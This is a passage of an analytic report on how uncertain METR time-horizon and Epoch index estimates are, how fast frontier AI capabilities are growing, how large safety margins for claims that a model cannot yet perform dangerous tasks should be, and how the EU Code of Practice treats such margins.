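Even the 50% horizon is a weak guide to whether a model will fail a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task of that length could belong to any of these groups.

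### Why the upper limits are so high

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test suite by resampling the old one. The bootstrap picks families of similar tasks at random, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

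Resampling task families and tasks, as well as attempts, prevents repeated runs from making the interval too narrow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts had been independent and had succeeded at the rates predicted by the paper's baseline curve.

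METR's intervals for three successive Anthropic models were:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6 |

For earlier models, the limits were typically about a factor of two above and below the estimate. The intervals widened because an upper limit on ability depends on the tasks a model fails, and the newer models failed few tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths of more than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. A resample that happens to omit most of the remaining failures contains little data to limit the estimate from above.

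A single task could therefore change the result. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) also gives a rough cost for the remedy. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find someone to do it.

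When METR reported the Mythos Preview result, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the narrower interval is not a sign of better measurement. The bootstrap can only reuse tasks already in the suite, so it can't show how a model would do on longer ones.

The same limitation is worse when a model has failed every attempt. Every resample then contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval for the model's success rate runs from zero to zero. A developer who applied METR's procedure to such a record would report no uncertainty, although the exact upper bound after 20 failures is 14%.

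Assuming that the model would fail at longer tasks it was not tested on can tighten the upper limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for an OpenAI model answering without written reasoning. The estimated time horizon was 150 minutes on the available short-answer tasks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and a score of zero on each, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The assumption may be reasonable, but the interval is calculated as if the zeros were real results. Using this assumption in an inability argument would be circular, since the developer needs to establish that the model fails at long tasks.

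METR replaced the old chart on November 20, 2026. The new assessment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks relevant to AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks provide some of the failures needed to estimate an upper limit, but their lengths are themselves estimates, and METR's original bootstrap didn't account for errors in them.

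### The effect of analysis choices

METR's March 2026 analysis measured several sources of error that the bootstrap omits. The figures are for recent models at that time:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most |
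| Correction for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Smaller change |

The alternative curves included one that allowed a small chance of failure on even trivial tasks, and several with no fixed shape. A simple variant that gave all models the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more error through noise than the extra flexibility removed.

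METR concluded that reasonable choices generally left the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks was still the largest source of uncertainty. The first conclusion holds for one change at a time, but less well when several defensible changes are combined. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise in human times lowered the standard curve's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from the published value to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the published lower limit of 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes). With the same changes, two other curves gave estimates just below that limit, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes.

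The correction for human times is very uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate what the horizons would be without noise, METR added noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that trend backwards. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained increased Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0% and 150%.

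ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which made the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error would have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. METR's usual method ignores someone who gives up after ten hours, even though that attempt suggests that the task takes longer than that.

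Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They let the data determine the relationship and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve measures they used, their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope curve did.

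There could be another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where the old suite had no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line. If the relationship does flatten, a small improvement in the underlying ability could enable a model to complete tasks across a wide range of longer lengths at once. An interval based on the earlier, steeper part of the line would not account for this.

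### Unrepresentative tasks and changed training methods

The kind of task can matter far more than the choice of curve. METR's follow-up work found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A bootstrap over software tasks can't detect such a difference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into METR horizons. Work inside a company may also include tasks that nobody could finish, which would make the models look worse.

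Taken at face value, such results support an inability claim, because they imply that models do worse at messy real work than in tests. But tests can also understate what models can do. Cotra pointed to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months, when the measured horizon was 12 hours. These projects had unusually precise specifications. An inability claim about a dangerous task therefore depends on how closely the task resembles these projects, which the width of METR's interval doesn't reflect.

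New training methods add an error that grows with the length of the forecast. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled every six to seven months, while Faisal gives a recent figure of 3.6 months. If the newer pace held for a year, a forecast based on the older one would underestimate the horizon by a factor of almost three. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, drove much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Earlier models provide little information about the effect of that change.

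Fitting a curve also assumes that a trend exists. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. If a 95% interval contained the truth 95% of the time in those cases and half the time in the others, its overall coverage would be 68%. A forecaster can do better by rejecting tasks whose early results look irregular, but not when every model has scored zero, because those scores don't show whether a task will scale predictably.

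### Training runs that split into two groups

Randomness in training is hard to express as an interval when models near the floor split into two groups. Zhao and colleagues retrained copies of Qwen and found that the split depended on how much of the training data came from MMLU. At 5%, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, they formed two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around the level of guessing or better.

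The copies' ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a smooth distribution with a single peak. A developer could therefore see almost identical loss in repeated runs and wrongly conclude that chance played little part in what the model learned.

The researchers found an even sharper split in small models trained from scratch to turn English statements into questions. When trained on one mixture of data, some runs scored 0% on the examples that distinguished the correct grammatical rule from a simpler one, while others scored between 80% and 100%. The runs that failed had learned the simpler rule, so their scores were not about to rise slightly.

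If 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, which no run scores. A 95% prediction interval for the next run would have to include both zero and 90%. Reporting the 30% chance of success is more useful.

Less likely skills are more troubling. If only 4% of runs acquire a skill, an interval containing only zero will be correct 96% of the time. It meets the 95% standard but excludes the outcome that an inability claim is supposed to guard against. A forecaster who accepts at most a 1% chance of that outcome needs to know its probability, and good coverage at the 95% level doesn't show whether it is 4% or 0.4%.

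Zhao and colleagues also found that some runs succeeded in models much smaller than those in which most runs did. On an addition task, no single-layer model learned the general method, however wide it was. Some three-layer models did, though most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. A forecast based on the typical run would therefore predict the first success too late if several developers were training models of the smaller size. These were small models, and the effect may be weaker in large ones.

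### How often stated intervals have held

Forecasters usually test prediction intervals by fitting the method to results from older models, forecasting the results of newer models that the fit did not use, and counting how many of those results fall inside the intervals. They have to settle on the method before looking at the newer results.

Few forecasts near the floor have been tested this way. Howe's intervals held in 19 of 20 runs, so their true coverage could be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. The milestone method's intervals held for only three of Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks when every correct answer counted, so their true coverage could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Snell and colleagues scored only their best estimates of when a skill would emerge, so the coverage of their intervals is unknown.

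The closest thing to a test of the intervals for time horizons came in January 2026, when METR enlarged its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This is mild evidence for the intervals, because the new suite kept many of the old tasks. The two sets of estimates therefore shared much of their error and were more likely to agree than if all the tasks had been new.

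Some estimates from Nguyen and Fithian's curves fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The largest changes were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the suite had many tasks and the published intervals were comparatively narrow. Both calculations used the same data, so they differed because of the choice of curve. An interval that includes only sampling error becomes less trustworthy as data accumulates, because it narrows while the error from a wrong curve remains.

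Human forecasters can allow for influences that a formula omits, but their recent record is also poor. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Extrapolating the older trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed the figure would exceed 100 hours.

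GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is close to the top of the January range. That doesn't settle whether the first forecast was sound, since METR had changed the tasks by then and another model may have done better. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should also miss the outcome 40% of the time. The larger difficulty is that the measured outcome is also uncertain. If a horizon is measured at 12 hours but could be anywhere from 5 to 66, the measurement can't show whether the true horizon was between 15 and 40 hours.

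*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most and predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

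Todd's review shows the direction of the errors more clearly than it shows coverage. It is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because faster-than-expected progress in those 18 months made many of them wrong together. The direction of the errors is still a warning for inability claims, because forecasters who underestimate progress will expect failure to last longer than it does. Naam's comparison points the other way for everyday work, but a claim that a model will keep failing a well-defined test resembles the forecasts that Todd scored.

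### Widening an interval from past misses

A forecaster with a long enough record can use it to correct future intervals. For each past forecast, the forecaster divides the size of the miss by the standard error stated at the time. With k such results in order from smallest to largest, the multiplier q is the one in position

(k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the permitted share of misses. The new interval is the forecast plus or minus q standard errors. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it gives coverage of at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the misses were equally likely to occur in any order.

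With 19 past forecasts and α at 5%, the position is 19, so q is the largest miss on record. If that miss was 3.4 standard errors, the corrected interval is 1.7 times as wide as the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way. On a logarithmic scale, an interval that extended by a factor of two in each direction would now extend by a factor of 3.3.

With 18 cases or fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list, and the method gives no finite 95% interval. The highest coverage it can guarantee from k cases is k/(k + 1), so 99% coverage takes at least 99 cases. An inability claim fails only if the model succeeds early, so a developer could count only early successes as misses, but would still need the same number of cases.

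A developer that makes one forecast every six months would need nine and a half years to collect 19 forecasts. Forecasting several tasks at once helps less than the number of tasks suggests, because a breakthrough in training can affect them all. With ten tasks per round and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the design effect reduces each round to about 1.8 independent cases. By this rough estimate, collecting the equivalent of 19 independent forecasts would still take more than five years.

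Over such a period, the old cases would stop being comparable to new ones. METR has changed its task suite twice in 2026, and models now improve faster than they did when it began. If misses have been growing, the early ones make the multiplier too small. Giving more weight to recent cases reduces that bias but makes the small effective sample size even smaller.

First successes at dangerous tasks are rarer still, since each task can provide only one. A developer could use forecast errors from ordinary benchmarks, where scores are plentiful. But most of those forecasts start from models that already succeed some of the time, so their errors don't include the error of estimating a slope when every score so far is zero.

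## How much capability growth a margin must absorb

Test results start to go out of date as soon as testing ends, so the safety margin has to cover four risks. Before the next full assessment, the developer may release a better successor based on the old results, and users may learn to get more out of the current model. If a model does cross the dangerous level, testers can take months to notice. The developer also has to guess the pace of progress, and a guess that is too low makes the allowances for successors and late detection too small.

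### Three scales for measuring growth

Developers and evaluators measure capability growth in doublings of the time horizon, multiples of effective compute, or points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doublings are the simplest of these. A horizon that grows from one hour to eight has doubled three times.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, counting both computing power and algorithmic improvements, which Cotra (2026) calls "compute multipliers" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Doubling the computing power and using an algorithm that needs half as much quadruples effective compute.

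The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, which republishes the data, the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. A developer who states a margin in index points has to recalculate it after each refit.

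Converting between the index and the time horizon works tolerably on average but badly for individual models. If the index rises 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 roughly fits this rate, with a gain of 5 points over 1.3 doublings. But Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 the same score of 150, while METR put their horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, more than a doubling apart. Some of that gap is probably measurement error. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a doubling is a much smaller step at some task lengths than at others, so no single conversion rate could be right.

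Pretraining loss, which developers also use to track progress, is even harder to convert into capability growth. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch's own table lists them at about 129 and 147. Either gap is more than a year of growth at the recent pace, and a rule that required new tests only when pretraining loss improved would have missed it.

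### Growth over one assessment interval

If capability doubles every d months, then over an interval of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The factor is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

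A developer who assumes that capability doubles every seven months and tests every six months would leave a 1.8-fold margin. If capability actually doubles every 3.6 months, that margin lasts only about three months. The developer could then test twice as often or widen the margin to 3.2-fold. If the doubling time is two months, the original margin lasts about seven weeks.

Cotra notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The measured time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, so a margin sized for six months of growth on the older trend would have run out in less than half that time. Both measurements have very wide intervals, so the true growth could have been much smaller or larger.

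The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would change the six-month growth factor from 3.2 to between 2.9 and 3.6. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

### How fast models are improving now

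METR's doubling time has roughly halved, from seven months to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, already put it at about 3.5 months for recent models.

The Epoch index shows a similar change. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI also fitted a line with one bend, which rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

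The newest scores are above even the faster line. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch's November 11 newsletter reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic's best public score had risen 11.5 points in five months. If a developer had set a six-month margin in June from the trend of 14 points a year, the margin would have been 7 points, and scores would have passed it by early September if growth was steady. Refits and measurement error could account for a few of the extra points, since Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166.

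METR has studied the change of pace from inside one company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind that conclusion, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

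| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

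Some readers think the assessment shows something less dramatic. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry as a whole had not sped up twice. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

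These readings matter for next year's forecast, because a one-off gain may not repeat. They are less reassuring about a margin a developer has already set, because a jump uses up the margin just as a faster trend does, and with less warning. The slope dprkay reads from METR's chart, 29 points a year, amounts to 14 or 15 points in six months. A developer relying on the earlier pace would have allowed for about half that.

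### A sevenfold change on another scale

OpenAI's pretraining data show a much larger break. The company published the log-perplexity (a form of pretraining loss, where lower is better) of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fall over six months therefore rose from about 0.011 to 0.078.

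A developer shouldn't assume that dangerous capabilities have sped up by a factor of seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of December 5 on why the loss breaks from its trend when Epoch's and METR's capability indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a measure of single predictions would miss.

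gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is a period of catching up and will flatten. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have included it. Either way, a developer who had fitted the 2022–2025 line would have had no warning of the change, and that line looked very steady.

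The pace also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around 2024. The fourth, which Epoch built from WeirdML V2 benchmark results, fits a single straight line. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Anyone setting a margin has to judge whether a dangerous task resembles the first three measures or the fourth, and a fitted interval does not account for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

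### When the pace itself is rising

The arithmetic so far assumes that the doubling time stays constant until the next assessment. Cotra's November essay explains why it might not. If AI assistance has doubled the pace of overall progress while training compute has grown no faster than before, compute multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast. Finding multipliers takes experiments as well as labour, and AI assistance can't supply the computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights labour and experiments equally, labour must therefore increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, since each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

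Better models could then speed up the researchers further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months today and the pace itself doubles every year. The next six months would then bring as much progress as 7.2 months at today's rate, and the growth factor would be 4.0 instead of 3.2. Over a year, it would be 28 instead of 10. A short assessment interval limits the damage from wrongly assuming a constant pace better than any refinement of the forecast does.

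Forecasts of the acceleration have been too low so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The estimate was 1.5 or more in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later card, and 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included unreleased models. Part of that rise comes from better data about the same period, but a developer who based a margin on any of the earlier figures would still have made it too small.

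### Getting more from the same model

Elicitation can improve without anyone training a new model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed, which included better prompting, tools and scaffolding, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so one good technique could use up that whole allowance.

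Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. Each applied to particular benchmarks, and developers have since trained models to do much of what once took special prompting, such as reasoning step by step. Newer measurements give a better estimate of how much is left to gain.

Epoch's table lists several OpenAI models twice, in a standard version and in a "Pro" version that spends more computing time on each answer:

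| Model | Standard score | Pro score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The intervals overlap wherever Epoch gives them for both versions, so no single row is strong evidence of a gain. But all five differences are positive, and the recent ones are larger. A three-point gain equals about two and a half months of growth at the trend of 14 points a year. These gains come from extra computing time alone, without new tools or fine-tuning.

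Further training can add more capability. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later, it released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7, a difference equal to almost six months of growth on the later trend. V3's weights were public, so anyone with the skill and computing power could have attempted the same training.

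A small amount of training can also matter when success rates are very low. METR's research *Notes* describe an experiment that fine-tuned four reasoning models to follow instructions about what they write in their reasoning. On tasks unlike the training examples, average success rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A threefold rise would be hard to miss in an overall score, but it can go unnoticed when the success rate is near zero. For example, a model whose success rate rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 would still have a 98% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

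### Delay in detecting a crossing

Even a well-timed assessment may miss a model that has crossed the dangerous level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this with a single scale of danger and a set of tests spread along it. A model with true level y passes none of the tests above y and some of those below it. The testers estimate the model's level as that of the highest test it passes, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

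If r is the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate of detection per unit of the scale, and a model has gone a distance s beyond the threshold, the chance that the testers notice is

1 − e^(−rs)

when r is constant over that stretch. Suppose the scale is in doublings and r is 1. The model then has to go 0.7 doublings past the threshold before detection is as likely as not, and 3 doublings before it is 95% likely. At 3.6 months per doubling, 3 doublings take almost eleven months. If there are no tests at all just beyond the threshold, r is zero there and the crossing goes unnoticed until the model reaches the next test. For this reason, Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

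Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds money to the model. The simulation starts from METR's data and has these steps:

1. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, a new AI system appears. Its time horizon follows METR's old trend, doubling about every seven months.
2. Testing costs rise with task length. In METR's data, a task that took people twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run.
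3. A full evaluation covers every task length at which the system's success rate lies between 10% and 90%.
4. If the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest tasks first.
5. The simulated system attempts the remaining tasks, and the testers estimate whether it has crossed a threshold of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days.

Long tasks account for most of the cost, so halving the budget shortens the longest task testers can include by only about half. The effect on detection depends on how the testers turn results into an estimate. Bova compared METR's logistic curve with a weighted score, in which harder tasks count for more. Detection rose sharply at the threshold with the curve, even on a small budget. When testers used the weighted score, budgets well below the full amount delayed detection, and often the testers never detected that the model had crossed the threshold.

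Suppose a test has five levels, worth 1 to 5 points, and the alarm sounds at 10 points out of 15. If the testers can't afford to run the top two levels, the highest possible score is 6 and the alarm can never sound. A fitted curve avoids this problem because it uses success rates on shorter tasks to estimate the task length at which success would fall to 50%.

Bova recommends the logistic curve based on these results, but the simulation is biased towards it. The simulated systems follow the same kind of curve that the estimator fits, all with the same slope, although Bova found that the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. Real systems may depart from the curve on long tasks, and the 12-day threshold is about ten times as long as the longest task in METR's old suite. The simulation also leaves out poor elicitation, which Bova lists as a future extension. The reported delay is the median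 among runs in which detection eventually happened, so it excludes the worst outcomes. The seven-month doubling time also understates how much capability now grows during a delay, since a three-month lag covers about 0.8 doublings at today's pace, compared with about 0.4 under the old trend.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the models it had on July 15. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Sixteen weeks had passed since July 15, about one doubling at the current pace, and METR still would go no further than "plausible". Both organizations had extensive data, and the main difficulty was their disagreement about what it meant rather than a lack of tests.

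### Adding the parts together

These figures allow a rough calculation for a developer who tests every six months. It uses the Pro version of GPT-5.5 as the example of better elicitation and the 16 weeks above as the delay. For faster progress than expected, it uses the upper end of METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration, which is 2.8 times, compared with a main estimate of 1.9.

| Source of growth | Assumption | Doublings of the time horizon |
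|---|---|---|
| Successors | Six months at 3.6 months per doubling | 1.7 |
| Elicitation | 3 index points, at 4.2 points per doubling | 0.7 |
| Late detection | 16 weeks at the same pace | 1.0 |
| Faster pace than expected | Successors and delay both grow by 2.8/1.9 | 1.3 |
| Total | | 4.7 |

The total corresponds to a factor of about 26, or about 11 without the allowance for a faster pace. The older trend, applied to successors alone, gave 1.8. If an inability claim would fail at a time horizon of 160 hours, a margin of 26 would require the model's horizon today to be no more than about six hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon twice that long in early 2026.

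The sum may count some growth twice, because METR's trend already includes whatever the testers learned about running each new model. It also assumes that one company's acceleration on an index carries over to time horizons. However, 3 points is low for elicitation if outsiders can fine-tune the model, and using the DeepSeek gain would more than double that row. The exact total matters less than the small share that comes from the successors' expected growth, the part developers find easiest to forecast.

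### ARC-AGI-3: from the floor to 79% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a model has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's review, "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

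Suppose a developer had made an inability claim in March based on the near-zero scores, with the next assessment due in September. Progress between the two scores may well have been uneven, but a smooth S-shaped curve from 1% to 79% would have passed 10% after about three months and reached nearly half by September. Starting the curve at 0.1% lowers the September figure only to about a third. The claim would have failed well before the September assessment, and the benchmark would have been largely solved by the assessment after that.

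The Epoch index would not have given enough warning. The best public model in early March, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about 158.6, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. At the trend of 14 points a year, that rise takes 13 months, so even a forecaster who knew in March which index score corresponded to 79% would have expected a model to reach it in April 2027. A seven-point margin covers six months of growth at that rate, but within it the score could still have risen from 1% to about 13% on the same S-shaped curve.

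ARC-AGI-3 is a public challenge, so developers had a reason to work on it, and people are more likely to remember benchmarks that models beat quickly. Models still fail other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Models could learn a dangerous task quickly or keep failing it. Computer hacking, at least, is closer to ARC-AGI-3, since it draws on programming skills that developers are working hard to improve.

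Recent results on the benchmark also show how much elicitation can affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in another review.

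## What margins companies and regulators have stated

Published rules give developers little guidance on how large a safety margin should be. The European Union's code for advanced AI models requires a margin but leaves its size to each company. Anthropic set a numerical buffer in 2023 and dropped it a year later because it could not confidently predict the buffer's actual size with its methods.

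### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, which are those that could affect public health, security or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how a company can do this. The company divides a risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, computer attacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company that follows the Code is always claiming that its model has not yet reached some tier.

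Under Measure 4.1, the company must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that did not bring out the model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting round the safeguards. To account properly for past accuracy, the company would need to track how accurate earlier forecasts were, as the conformal method does.

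The Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate" and gives no number, unit or probability for it. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. Best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as the best method. If they all judge their margins informally, an informal margin could arguably meet the definition.

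Several other measures look ahead:

| Part of the Code | What the company must provide | Period or form |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | An estimate of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far | May be a time range or a probability distribution |
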